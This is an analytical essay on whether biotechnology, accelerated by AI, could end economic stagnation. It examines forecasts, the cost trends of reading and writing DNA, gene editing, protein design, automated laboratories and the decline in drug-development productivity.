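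AI is already contributing to research. Carollo and colleagues mention the use of AlphaFold to study proteins, AI tools that speed up AI research, and OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. None of these has yet measurably raised national productivity, which is unsurprising because discoveries usually take a long time to affect the economy.

Some forecasters go further and expect AI to make the economy grow by 10% a year or more. The economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas argued in September 2026 that even very rapid improvement in what AI can do wouldn't necessarily cause such growth. One reason to agree with them is that most production combines many kinds of work, and the kinds AI can't do become bottlenecks.

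Suppose AI takes over 30% of all work at no cost, and the people who did it move to the other 70%. If the economy needs every kind of work in fixed proportions, output can rise by at most 43% (1 ÷ 0.7), however capable AI becomes at its own share. Over twenty years, that would add 1.8% a year to growth. At 10% growth a year, output would reach the limit in under four years. The limit rises steeply as AI and robots learn to do more. If they could do 90% of all work, output could rise tenfold, enough for 24 years of growth at 10%. Double-digit growth therefore depends more on how quickly AI can take over the remaining work, including physical work such as nursing, building and running laboratory experiments, than on how good it becomes at the work it already does.

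## The argument that biology is the next frontier

If older fields of technology have become harder to improve, growth might recover once a younger field takes over. Many people who hope for this expect that field to be biology. Their argument has six premises, though hardly anyone states all of them.

1. Economic growth revives when a new field of technology opens.
2. Biology has enough uses to act as a general-purpose technology, as electricity did.
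3. The tools of biological engineering are improving fast.
4. Better tools lead to better products.
5. Those products would be large relative to the economy, or would greatly improve people's lives.
6. Biology offers more than rival candidates such as AI, energy and robotics.

If each of the six premises independently had an 80% chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be only 26%. A more modest version of the argument is that biology will greatly improve health, whether or not it raises productivity. This version doesn't need premises 1 and 2, and it could be true even if the productivity figures stayed weak, because GDP largely misses the value of longer life.

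### Forecasts from 2007 to 2026

The physicist Freeman Dyson predicted in The New York Review of Books in 2007 that biotechnology would enter people's homes and dominate the next fifty years at least as much as computers had the previous fifty. John von Neumann, a pioneer of computing, had expected computers to remain large, centralized machines. Dyson thought the public was making the same mistake about genetic engineering by associating it with large companies such as Monsanto. He expected gardeners to design roses with home kits and children to play games with real eggs and seeds. He thought that within a few decades engineered organisms could replace most of the chemical industry and a large part of mining and manufacturing. Engineered earthworms, for example, might extract aluminium from clay.

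Nearly twenty years later, Americans can buy glowing petunias and seeds for a purple tomato rich in antioxidants, according to the *Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026*. Buyers grow these plants but don't design them. By 1997, twenty years after the Apple II went on sale, more than a third of American households had a computer, so home biotechnology is well behind the pace that Dyson's analogy suggests.

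The National Intelligence Council's *The Future of Biotech* (2021) is more cautious. The council, which writes long-range forecasts for the US government, conceded that thirty years of predictions about curing disease, ending hunger and replacing petroleum had been followed by only incremental gains. It still expected biotechnology to transform a broader range of human life over the next twenty years, because computing and better data were making living matter more predictable. It also warned that regulation, high prices and public resistance could slow this transformation.

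The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up in 2022, is much less cautious. Its *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025) announces "a new industrial revolution" and predicts that factories using engineered cells will bring production of critical chemicals back to the United States by 2035, and that microbes will mine the Moon and Mars by the 2050s. The commission is mainly worried about China and asks Congress for at least $15 billion over five years, so it has a reason to make the technology sound imminent and decisive. Competition with China is also partly a separate issue from stagnation, because a country can lead in biotechnology without its economy growing any faster than it did in 1960.

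Stanford's review is the most explicit about how widely biotechnology could be used. It calls biotechnology an emerging general-purpose technology because once bioengineers learn to encode something in DNA, people could grow it wherever they need it. Like Dyson, it compares biotechnology with computing before the personal computer, and predicts a similar transformation within two decades.

### Amodei's compressed century

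Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicts in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. That period begins only once "powerful AI" exists. He defines this as a system that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and can work alone for weeks, direct experiments through robots or people, and run as millions of copies. In 2024 he thought such a system might arrive as early as 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he wrote that it could be one or two years away or considerably further.

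Amodei estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from a few major discoveries, such as CRISPR gene editing, which occur about once a year. Most of them are ways of measuring living systems or intervening in them precisely. He believes that with many more talented researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often, because the same few people tend to make them repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. He adds that many could have come years earlier, and that many came from small projects that few people thought promising. Most also don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue them in parallel.

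He concedes that intelligence alone can't remove every obstacle. Cells take days to grow and animal experiments take months. Data are often too noisy to isolate the effect of interest, and the body's chemistry is so interconnected that it is hard to change one part predictably. Clinical trials add years. Because of these limits, he predicts a tenfold acceleration and is very sceptical of a hundredfold one. He thinks trials would go faster if drugs worked better, since much of the time in a trial is needed to detect small benefits, and he cites the Covid vaccines, which by his count won approval in nine months.

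Amodei's numbers don't quite give a tenfold acceleration. If major discoveries drive half of progress and become ten times as frequent, while the other half continues at its old pace, progress is 5.5 times as fast (0.5 × 10 + 0.5). Ten years would then bring 55 years of progress, and five years would bring about 27. A tenfold acceleration would require nearly everything else to speed up as well, including the trials. The speed of testing limits how quickly a discovery can become a treatment, even if, as Amodei thinks, most of the rest of progress follows from the major discoveries.

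CRISPR is also a weaker example than he suggests. He writes that biologists had known of it since the 1980s and took another 25 years to see that it could edit genes. They had noticed the repeated sequences in bacterial DNA by 1987, but nobody showed by experiment that these belonged to an immune system until 2007. Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and colleagues turned that system into a programmable cutting tool in 2012. A cleverer reader of the literature might have shortened the first twenty years, but much of the work was in the laboratory.

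The history of medical research also casts doubt on the forecast. In Bloom and colleagues' figures for heart disease, several times more research produced roughly the same yearly gain in years of life. Amodei could answer that brilliant scientists would have done better than these ordinary ones. That is possible, but the forecast would then depend on talent mattering far more than the number of researchers, and the evidence for that is mostly anecdotal.

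The biologist Niko McCarty accepts Amodei's goal but thinks his essay passes too quickly over laboratory work. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, McCarty writes that researchers often can't predict whether a plant gene will make a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli* without trying it, and inserting a gene takes up to a week. He quotes Sam Rodriques, head of the research organization FutureHouse, whose laboratory spent six months tracing one project's repeated failures to a chemical leaking from a rubber gasket. A brilliant AI might have suspected the gasket sooner, but it would have needed a robot that could notice an oily film in a dish.

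Fast approval also requires an outcome that appears quickly. Pfizer's and Moderna's Covid vaccine trials could finish within months because the disease was spreading fast, and fewer than 200 cases in each trial were enough to show that the vaccine worked. Showing that a drug prevents Alzheimer's could take years, even if the drug works perfectly. Amodei acknowledges this problem for drugs against ageing and hopes that better laboratory models of the body will shorten the wait.

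His forecast is best read as an upper estimate of what could happen if powerful AI arrives and laboratories keep up. It has already influenced his company's work. Fortune's *Anthropic announces partnerships with Allen Institute and Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (2026) reports that the essay inspired Jonah Cool, who spoke to the magazine about Anthropic's work with the two institutes.

### Whether new fields revive growth

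Electricity and computing support the claim that new fields revive growth. American productivity growth doubled after 1913, as factories adopted electric motors, and rose again in the mid-1990s with computers and the internet. But people tend to call a field a frontier only after it has succeeded, which makes new fields look like a more reliable source of growth than they are. Nuclear power, a new field in the 1950s, did little for national productivity. Strange Loop Canon's *Possible end of the great stagnation* points out that the arrival of a new field doesn't show whether its gains will be lasting or brief.

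The history of biotechnology complicates the case for biology as the next frontier. In 1973, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer led the first experiments to put recombinant DNA, made by joining DNA from different sources, into living bacteria. Fernald dates the first break in American productivity growth to the same year. The modern biotechnology industry has therefore existed for the whole period of the slowdown. Opening this field was not enough to prevent the slowdown, though it obviously didn't cause it.

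NSCEB uses older precedents. It argues that chemistry became a field of design in the 1880s, leading to plastics and synthetic fibres, and that physics did so in the 1940s, leading to semiconductors and computers. It says biology is now making the same shift. American productivity growth didn't speed up until about thirty years after the 1880s, and the computer boom began about fifty years after the 1940s. If biology follows with similar delays, the gains from a shift in the 2020s would arrive between the 2050s and the 2070s. Counting the same delays from 1973 would put the gains between 2003 and 2023, but nothing in the recent productivity figures suggests that biology caused the rise since 2022.

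The history makes it reasonable to expect that any revival will involve a new field, but it gives little reason to expect a revival soon or from any particular field.

### Whether biology is a general-purpose technology

A general-purpose technology keeps improving, spreads widely, and leads to inventions in the industries that use it. Biology clearly meets the first criterion, because the cost of reading DNA has fallen steeply and researchers can now edit it precisely. It is harder to show that biology meets the other two.

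Stanford University cites a 2020 estimate that biotechnology already accounts for about 5% of American GDP, and by NSCEB's count more than 90% of American soybeans, corn and cotton come from plants that biotechnology has altered. But most uses are in farming, medicine and industrial materials. Banks, schools and shops depend on electricity and computers, and have little use for engineered cells. Stanford also cites a McKinsey estimate that biological processes could eventually make around 60% of the world's physical inputs, but goods are only about a fifth of the American economy. Health care is about another 18% of GDP, so biology could plausibly transform somewhat under two-fifths of the economy. That is broad for a single field, though much narrower than electricity's reach.

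In *Could Machine Learning be a General Purpose Technology?*, Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis (2022) compared 21 emerging technologies using online job advertisements from 2010 to 2019. A technology is probably spreading if employers in many industries want people who know it. They measured this with a Gini coefficient, which is near zero when advertisements are spread evenly across industries and near one when a single industry places almost all of them. In 2019 telecommunications and robotics were the most widespread, and machine learning was in the top five. CRISPR and quantum computing were the most concentrated. Machine learning also had the most advertisements for research jobs, and those were spread across many industries.

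This is good evidence that CRISPR was not a general-purpose technology by 2019, but it doesn't rule out biology. Scientists had been editing genes with CRISPR for only seven years, and machine learning did not look widespread in 2010 either. CRISPR is also just one tool, and Feldman and Yoon (2012), in *An empirical test for general purpose technology*, examined an older and broader one, the recombinant DNA method that Cohen and Boyer patented. They compared patents connected with it to a control group with similar origins, and treated the method as a credible candidate. However, patents record inventions, and Goldfarb and colleagues point out that they are weak evidence of how many firms use those inventions.

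Whether biology is a general-purpose technology depends on what counts as one technology. *Position* (2023), a paper about language models, lists four criteria from the economists Richard Lipsey and Kenneth Carlaw, including that a general-purpose technology should be a single, recognizable one. Biology in the broadest sense includes brewing, breeding and vaccines, so it passes any test of wide use, but some of these are thousands of years old. CRISPR is new and recognizable but has few uses outside the life sciences. Advocates sometimes use the broad definition to show how large biology is and the narrow one to show how fast it is improving.

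Solutions are also harder to reuse in engineered biology than in electrical engineering. A motor that works in a textile mill will probably work in a sawmill, but a yeast strain that makes one drug ingredient usually needs a great deal of new work before it can make another. According to Stanford University, nobody fully understands any natural cell, and even the simplest microbes need more than seventy genes whose purpose is unknown. Bioengineers therefore still rely on trial and error. If they could predict what a design would do before building it, each success would make the next one cheaper, and biology would work much more like a general-purpose technology. It now works as one mainly within the life sciences.

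### AI, energy and robotics

AI has a stronger claim than biology to be the next general-purpose technology. It works in both offices and laboratories, and a new use often needs no new equipment. A Strange Loop Canon post compared several possible ways out of stagnation and rated CRISPR's likely effect between those of keyhole surgery and penicillin. It said AI would be the ultimate general-purpose technology if it could be made to work, and AI has since made much progress towards that. The post also noted that testing whether a software idea is feasible costs a few million dollars, while testing a biotechnology idea can cost a billion. Biology's advantage is that demand for a product such as a cure for cancer is not in doubt.

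Robotics would remove a different obstacle, the shortage of physical labor. If AI takes over desk work, physical work will increasingly limit growth. Capable robots could help with building, nursing and running experiments, while biology has no comparable way to relieve a shortage of builders. Robots are already used in many industries, as the job advertisements show.

Cheap energy would also affect every industry, but electricity is such a small part of American spending that the gain would be small unless cheap energy made new industries possible. Biology has also become somewhat less competitive as a source of energy. Dyson imagined crops with silicon leaves that would turn sunlight into fuel ten times as efficiently as ordinary plants, which capture about 1% of the sunlight's energy. Nobody has grown such a plant, and since 2007 the price of ordinary silicon solar panels has fallen by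 more than 90%.

The case for biology is stronger when fields are compared by their effect on human welfare rather than on economic output. Amodei chose biology because he thinks it has the greatest potential to improve human life directly, and he doesn't claim that it would add more to GDP than robots or cheap energy. OpenAI (2026), in *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures*, goes further, claiming that the life sciences have done more for human welfare than any other applied science. OpenAI notes that infectious disease caused about a third of American deaths in 1900. Much of the early decline in those deaths came from clean water and sewers, so engineers deserve a good part of the credit, but biologists deserve some too because germ theory had shown why clean water mattered.

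It is also unclear whether biology and AI are competing candidates for the next frontier. Recombinant DNA, CRISPR and the Covid vaccines relied on little or no modern AI, so biology can advance without it. But the National Intelligence Council, NSCEB and Amodei expect faster progress than before mainly because of better computing. NSCEB says that the complexity of cells has kept biology from becoming fully engineerable, and it expects AI to solve the problem. To that extent, the forecast that biology will soon accelerate depends on AI.

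An AI that could speed up biology tenfold could presumably also speed up chemistry, materials science and software, and researchers in some of those fields don't have to wait for cells to grow or follow patients over time. This weakens the case for biology as the leading frontier. Counting the same gains under both AI and biology would also exaggerate the total.

In biology, AI depends on what biologists measure. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from structures that researchers had worked out over decades, mostly one at a time. Stanford University notes that no similar model exists for whole cells, and that current measurement methods may not be good enough to build one. Because someone still has to pay for the experiments and wait for the results, it makes most sense to treat biology as a frontier partly separate from AI, though its pace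 increasingly depends on AI.

### Medicine as an example of stagnation

According to The Week's summary of his 2011 essay on stagnation, Peter Thiel argued that true breakthroughs in medicine and biotechnology had slowed, and he warned of a "technological famine" in agriculture. Medicine and farming are the two largest uses of biotechnology, so anyone who agrees with Thiel but hopes that biology will end the stagnation has to explain what has changed since then.

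Biomedicine has changed a fair amount since 2011, when nobody had used CRISPR to edit a human gene. American regulators approved the first CRISPR treatment, for sickle cell disease, in 2023, and by then billions of people had received messenger RNA vaccines. Cowen, who shared much of Thiel's diagnosis, concluded in 2020 that stagnation in the biomedical sciences was almost certainly over. When Thiel made his argument, Kevin Drum, a journalist at *Mother Jones*, replied that researchers were working on harder problems, such as gene sequencing, and that slow results didn't mean innovation was declining.

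These advances are real, but they only partly answer the objection. People could also cite impressive examples during the thirty years of forecasts that the National Intelligence Council found disappointing. Thiel himself attributes slow progress in the world of atoms to regulation, and medicine is heavily regulated. Neither CRISPR nor AI directly changes that. Optimists need to show that the new tools are producing more treatments, or much better ones, for the money spent.

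### The cost of misuse

Dyson called the dangers of biotechnology "real and serious", and anyone making the argument after him has to address them. NSCEB warns that an enemy could engineer a disease to attack people, crops or livestock. Accidents are possible too. Some of the changes that would make biology more useful, such as cheap tools that anybody can operate, would also make it harder to control. This is a particular problem for Dyson's vision, in which children design organisms at home.

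If misuse caused one pandemic every fifty years, and each cost a tenth of a year's GDP, the average loss would be roughly 0.2% of GDP a year. Biological progress that raised annual growth by 0.1 percentage points would offset that annual loss within two years, because the gains accumulate. But this calculation leaves out the deaths, which would matter far more than the lost output, and it assumes that the economy recovers. A much worse pandemic could outweigh any plausible gain in growth.

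Better biology would also help with defence, by detecting outbreaks sooner and producing vaccines faster. It is uncertain how much this would help, because an attacker can choose the disease and when to release it, while defenders have to make and distribute a treatment for everyone. The National Intelligence Council expects that accidents or public pressure could lead governments to ban or restrict research, so even a small accident could slow useful work as well as dangerous work.

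## The tools of biological engineering and how fast they improve

The case for biological engineering depends on its tools improving fast and on better tools leading to better products. The usual evidence of fast improvement is the cost of reading a human genome, which fell about 180,000-fold between 2001 and 2022. Biological engineers also need several other tools, most of which have improved more slowly.

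The tools of biological engineering all work on DNA or on the proteins it encodes. DNA is a long molecule built from four kinds of chemical unit, called bases and written A, C, G and T. The human genome has about 3 billion bases. A gene is a stretch of DNA that usually contains the instructions for making a protein. Proteins are chains of smaller molecules that fold into particular shapes, and they perform most of the tasks in a cell, such as digesting sugar or carrying oxygen. Changing a cell's DNA can therefore change what the cell does.

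Engineers can read DNA (sequencing), write new DNA (synthesis), change the DNA inside living cells (gene editing), and predict or design proteins on a computer. They combine these tools in a cycle of designing, building, testing and learning. To make yeast produce a drug ingredient, for example, engineers choose proteins that might carry out the chemical steps, order DNA that encodes them and put it into the yeast. They grow the yeast, measure how much of the ingredient it makes, and sequence its DNA to check that the new genes are intact. If the yield is poor, they use the results to choose better proteins and repeat the cycle. The length of the project depends on how long each cycle takes and how many it needs.

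### Reading DNA

Frederick Sanger's method from the 1970s, which laboratories used to sequence the first human genome, reads DNA strands a few hundred bases long. Newer machines copy millions of shorter fragments at once and detect a signal as each base joins the copy. Software then works out where each fragment belongs. Because the fragments are short and the machines make mistakes, laboratories usually read each part of the genome about 30 times. A third method pulls single DNA molecules through tiny pores. According to Stanford University, some of these sequencers plug into a computer's USB port.

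Since 2001, NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute, has tracked the cost of sequencing at the centres it funds. DataHub's *The Evolution of DNA Sequencing Costs* gives the institute's latest figure as $525 a genome in 2022. The table compares these costs with the price of writing DNA. Most of the writing prices come from the analyst Robert Carlson (2022), who began collecting them in 2000. The last row comes from the price list (*Gene Synthesis*) and 2020 prospectus of Twist Bioscience, a large American supplier.

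| Cost or price | Period | Start | End | Average change a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a human genome | 2001–2007 | $95.3 million | $7.1 million | −35% |
| Reading a human genome | 2007–2011 | $7.1 million | $7,743 | −82% |
| Reading a human genome | 2011–2022 | $7,743 | $525 | −22% |
| Writing a short strand, per base | 1995–2017 | $0.75 | $0.05 | −12% |
| Writing a gene, per base | 1999–2017 | $25 | $0.02 | −33% |
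| Writing a gene fragment, per base, list price | 2020–2026 | $0.07 | $0.07 | 0% |

From 2001 to 2022, the cost of reading a genome fell by an average of 44% a year. NHGRI compares this with Moore's law. If computing power at a given price doubles every two years, the cost of computing falls by 29% a year. Sequencing costs fell slightly faster than that until 2007, vastly faster for the next four years, and more slowly after 2011. The steep fall began when the centres switched from Sanger's method to the newer machines, so it was largely due to a single change of technology and is a poor guide to the future.

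NHGRI's figures are estimates for a typical genome rather than the cost of particular ones. As Wetterstrand and LoTempio explain in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, the institute multiplies the cost of reading a million bases by the number of bases a genome requires. The newer machines produce shorter fragments, so the institute began assuming that a laboratory reads each base 30 times instead of 6. The cost per base therefore fell faster than the cost per genome, with the cost per base falling by about 88% a year between 2007 and 2011. But since 2008 the institute has also assumed that a finished human genome is available as a guide, which makes the fragments much easier to place. The figures include labour and machines but leave out quality control and most of the analysis.

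The manufacturer Ultima Genomics advertised an $80 genome in February 2025 (Ultima Genomics, 2025) and later cut the price to $60 (Ultima Genomics, 2026), a fall of about 16% a year. These prices are not comparable with NHGRI's $525. The $80 price was based on 24 cents per million fragments, so it buys about 330 million fragments, roughly enough to read a genome 30 times, and leaves nothing for staff, the machine or preparing the sample.

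University price lists give a better idea of what researchers pay. The University of Wisconsin's *Ultima Short Read Sequencing* lists $3,242 for a wafer, the disc on which the machine reads DNA, and $70 to prepare each sample. The University of Minnesota Genomics Center's *Ultima UG100 WGS* describes a 2025 project that fitted 24 human genomes on a wafer. These figures imply a cost of about $205 a genome before analysis. The centre says its project, with about 900 people, cost the same as an older test that checks only selected positions in the genome. Cheaper machines may be less thorough. Illumina, Ultima's main rival, objects that Ultima's accuracy figures exclude 4.2% of the genome.

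The number of bases that one person can read in a day has recently grown much faster than Moore's law, according to synthesis.cc's *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025* (2025). One of Ultima's sequencing machines can read more than 30,000 genomes a year, and starting a run takes about an hour of a person's time. Sequencing costs have fallen more slowly than output per worker has risen because laboratories also have to pay for chemicals and machines.

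### Writing DNA

Most suppliers make DNA by adding one base at a time to a growing strand. Even if each addition works 99.5% of the time, only 37% of strands will be complete after 200 additions. Suppliers therefore make short strands and join them into genes, but some errors remain. Twist's 2020 prospectus, quoted in CapEdge's *Synthetic biology products*, gives an error rate of one base in 3,000 for its cheaper genes. At that rate, about 40% of the copies of a 1,500-base gene contain at least one error, and customers who need a perfect copy pay more.

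The price of writing a gene fell by 33% a year between 1999 and 2017, about as fast as the cost of sequencing fell before 2007. Progress since then has been much slower. Twist charged 7 cents a base for gene fragments and 9 cents for perfect copies in 2020, and its lowest list prices are the same today, which makes them somewhat cheaper after inflation. BioBricks' *Gene synthesis price, compared on published per-base rates* found prices of 7 to 15 cents at four suppliers in August 2026. Ending the comparison with Twist's 7 cents in 2026 instead of Carlson's figure of 2 cents in 2017 reduces the average decline since 1999 to 20% a year. The two prices may not cover the same product, so the true rate is uncertain.

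Even the fast decline in the price of DNA before 2017 may overstate technical progress. Carlson notes that suppliers often charged less than the DNA cost to make, and that many went bankrupt. Their investors therefore subsidized some of the decline.

Demand probably explains much of the difference between reading and writing DNA. The Human Genome Project created a large market for sequencing machines, and every new patient or tumour is another genome to read. A company that designs a useful gene needs to buy it only once, because cells copy the DNA every time they divide. Carlson contrasts this with computer chips, where each better device needs more transistors. Customers bought more synthetic DNA as its price fell, but not enough to increase the industry's revenue much in the decade before 2022. That gave suppliers little reason to invest in better methods. Carlson thinks greater demand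 is most likely to come from data storage, because each file would require its own DNA.

Prices also don't reflect some improvements. Twist took six to nine working days to make a gene fragment in 2020 and now ships some in two. Ansa Biotechnologies, which builds DNA with enzymes instead of the usual chemicals, can make pieces up to 50,000 bases long. Writing DNA is still far more expensive than reading it. At 7 cents a base, the fragments for a human genome would cost $210 million, about a million times as much as reading one, and someone would still have to join them. In 2025 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, committed £10 million to developing tools for building human chromosomes.

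### Changing DNA in living cells

CRISPR gene editing uses a protein that cuts DNA and a short guide molecule that directs the protein to a matching sequence of about 20 bases. The cell repairs the cut, often with small mistakes that disable the gene. Researchers can also supply a new sequence for the cell to copy into the gap, but many cells don't use it. Earlier methods usually required engineers to build a new protein for each target, whereas with CRISPR they can order a new guide.

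Gene editing has no standard cost curve, so its progress is easier to judge by what researchers can do with it. In 2016 Alexis Komor, David Liu and colleagues introduced base editing, which chemically converts one base into another without cutting both strands of the DNA. In cultured cells, they corrected about 15–75% of the copies of a gene and usually caused unwanted insertions or deletions in no more than 1%. Their first editors could change C to T, and a 2017 version could change A to G. In 2019 Liu's laboratory introduced prime editing, which can make any single-base change as well as small insertions or deletions.

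Designing an editor has also become faster. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a base editor made for that child's mutation about six months after the diagnosis.

Two problems limit what editing can do. The editor has to reach enough of the right cells, which is much easier in the liver than in the brain. Researchers also have to know which change to make. That is simple when a single mutation causes a disease, but hundreds of small genetic differences affect the risk of heart disease or diabetes, and correcting any one of them would usually do little.

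### Predicting and designing proteins

Biologists have long been able to read a protein's sequence from its gene, but finding its shape could take months or years of laboratory work. DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence. Every two years, research groups test such programs on proteins whose shapes are known but unpublished. Versions of AlphaFold had the best median accuracy on the hardest proteins in both 2018 and 2020, scoring about 60 out of 100 and then 87. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for about 200 million proteins, roughly a thousand times as many as researchers had worked out by experiment.

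AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA and drug molecules. But Stanford University says that existing data may be inadequate for predicting how proteins move or interact with drugs, and that proteins embedded in cell membranes remain difficult. Many proteins work by changing shape, but most of the structures AlphaFold trained on show a protein in a single position, which gives only limited help in designing a drug.

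Other programs work in the opposite direction and propose a new protein that should do a particular job. An AI model called Chai-2 designs antibodies, which are proteins that attach to a specific target. Many modern drugs are antibodies. In July 2025, 16% of Chai-2's designs worked in laboratory tests. Stanford University compares this with less than 1% for conventional screening, in which laboratories test thousands or millions of candidates. At a 16% success rate, a laboratory has to test about six candidates on average to find one that works, instead of more than 100.

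The model's success rate evidently varies widely between targets. Chai Discovery, the company that made the model, tested up to 20 designs for each of 52 targets and found at least one working antibody for half of them. If every design had had the average 16% chance of working, 20 designs would have yielded at least one working antibody for about 97% of targets. "Working" here means only that the antibody attaches to its target, and a drug has to do much more than that.

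### From genomes to whole cells

AI models can also write DNA. Evo 2 learned patterns from natural genomes, much as a language model learns from text. Samuel King, Brian Hie and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had used Evo models to design about 300 genomes for a virus that infects bacteria, and that 16 of them produced working viruses. This is impressive because all the genes in a genome have to work together. But the virus's genome has only about 5,000 bases, compared with 12 million in yeast.

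Nobody can reliably tell what an unfamiliar stretch of DNA will do just by reading it, so new sequences have to be tested. Stanford University identifies this testing as a bottleneck because computers can produce new sequences much faster than laboratories can try them.

Predicting how a whole cell will behave is harder still, because a cell contains thousands of kinds of protein that affect one another, and their amounts change with time and conditions. Some researchers hope to train "virtual cells" that would predict the effect of a drug or a genetic change without an experiment. The results so far are poor. Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders (2025) tested five large AI models and two smaller ones on predicting how cells respond when researchers alter one or two genes. None did better than deliberately simple methods, such as adding together the separate effects of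 the two genes.

More data may improve these models, as it did for proteins. But they need much more of it, because a protein usually has one or a few main shapes, while a cell can respond differently depending on its type, surroundings and history. Stanford University expects the best results from combining AI with physical models of how molecules move inside cells.

### Automated laboratories

Robots can measure liquids, move samples between instruments and run overnight, and AI can now choose the experiments. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had directed an automated laboratory in testing more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. The best mixture cut the cost of production by 40%. This is good evidence that AI can improve a process when each test is quick and the result is a number. However, the experiments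 covered only one standard test protein and avoided the delay of growing cells.

Connecting the instruments is often difficult. A computational biologist who works with an automated laboratory asked Anthropic's Claude to check whether various instruments had suitable software connections. The biologist's *Notes On Instrument APIs Critiques I Delegated to Claude* (Omics! Omics!, 2026) describes documentation with broken links, contradictory instructions and unexplained error codes, and instruments that returned measurements without units. An experienced technician might guess the right unit, but a wrong guess by an automated system could ruin hundreds of experiments before anyone noticed. Manufacturers could fix most of these problems fairly cheaply.

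Automation helps most when researchers can run many experiments at once. A robot might test 1,000 yeast strains in the time a person takes to test 20, which makes it more likely that one of them works, but it can't make the yeast grow faster.

### Whether cheap tools mean fast progress

Sequencing is only one input to research, so how much a lower price speeds up a project depends on how long the other steps take. According to *Sequencing Costs*, a guide for researchers who train AI models on biological data, a sequencing run takes one or two days, but growing the cells beforehand takes one to three weeks.

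Suppose one round of an engineering project takes 25 days: two to design a gene, four for the supplier to make it, 14 to grow the cells, two to sequence them and three to analyse the results. Instant sequencing would shorten the round by only 8%. If every step except growing the cells became instant, the round would still take 14 days, so progress would be less than twice as fast. Better predictions could help more, because they reduce the number of rounds. A project that needs five rounds instead of ten takes half as long even if no step gets faster. The improvement from 1% to 16% in antibody design may therefore be worth more to drug researchers than another fall in the price of sequencing a genome.

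This calculation leaves out experiments that only cheap tools make possible. UK Biobank, a British medical research project, has sequenced the genomes of about 490,000 volunteers and linked them to health records. At 2007 prices, the sequencing would have cost about $3.5 trillion. Researchers can use such data to find genes that affect disease, which helps them work out what to edit. Cheap sequencing has changed biology, even though it hasn't shortened the typical experiment much.

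After finding that a gene affects a disease, researchers still have to learn what the gene does, in which cells, and what else would happen if they changed it. Crop yields are a rough test of whether cheaper sequencing speeds up progress. The cost of sequencing a genome fell about 75,000-fold between 2001 and 2015, but the yields that Bloom and colleagues studied kept rising at roughly their old pace. Plant breeders can take a decade to turn a discovery into a new variety, so some of the benefit would have come after 2015.

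## What drug development shows about turning biology into products

Drug companies have used the tools of modern biology on a large scale for decades, so their record is a good test of whether better tools lead to better products. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs that American regulators approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending fell about a hundredfold.

Jack Scannell, then an investment analyst, and three colleagues described this decline in a 2012 paper, "Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency". They called it Eroom's law, after Moore's law with "Moore" spelled backwards. They found that the number of new drugs the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved per dollar of the industry's research spending halved about every nine years. Because research takes years to produce a drug, they also compared approvals with earlier spending,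 and the trend hardly changed. By 2010 companies were spending an average of $2.17 billion per new drug, including the cost of failures. According to the blog post *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*, a single drug would cost more than the world's entire output if the trend continued until 2329.

The tools improved greatly over the same period. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) cites estimates that the number of drug-like molecules one chemist could make in a year rose 800-fold in the 1980s and 1990s, and that the cost of testing a collection of molecules against a protein has fallen tenfold since the mid-1990s. Yet drugs are more likely to fail in human trials now than in the 1970s.

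Counting approvals treats every drug as equal, although a Covid vaccine is worth far more than a slightly better antihistamine. Scannell concedes this in *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, but shows that financial measures worsened too. The industry's profits were about twice its research spending in the early 1960s and are now below it. Bloom and colleagues' figures for years of life saved also point to falling research productivity, so the choice of measure is unlikely to explain the whole decline.

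### Four proposed causes

The 2012 paper proposed four causes. The first is the "better than the Beatles" problem. Pop musicians would struggle if every new song had to be better than the Beatles, people never tired of the old records, and the records were almost free. Drug companies are in roughly that position, because old drugs work as well as ever and their prices often fall by about 90% after their patents expire. Cheap generic copies rose from a third of American prescriptions in 1994 to more than 90%. A new blood-pressure pill may be no harder to discover than the old ones, but few people would pay for it. Companies therefore move to diseases such as Alzheimer's, where research has mostly failed.

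The second cause is the "cautious regulator". In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress required companies to prove that their drugs worked. Regulators have added requirements after later scandals and seldom removed them. These requirements clearly raised costs, but they can't easily explain a decline that began before 1962 and continued for half a century.

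The third is a tendency to "throw money at it". Research was so profitable for so long that companies answered most problems with more staff and bigger budgets. The fourth is a bias towards "brute force". Companies overestimated how much molecular biology and rapidly testing huge numbers of molecules would improve the odds of success in patients.

Scannell told Lubroth, in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, that these causes still broadly explain the period up to 2010, though he would now blame society's expectations more than regulators. In the 1950s, doctors tried new drugs on patients more freely than most people would accept today. The four causes are hard to separate because they reinforce one another, and the paper did not estimate how much each contributed.

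### The partial recovery since 2010

The decline stopped at about the time Scannell and colleagues described it. Pande, Richardson and Conde (2020), in *Journal Club*, note that the 2012 paper's data ended in 2010, which now looks like the turning point. The FDA had been approving 20 to 30 new drugs a year, and the number has since roughly doubled. *Is machine learning taking over drug discovery?* gives a recent figure of around 50 a year.

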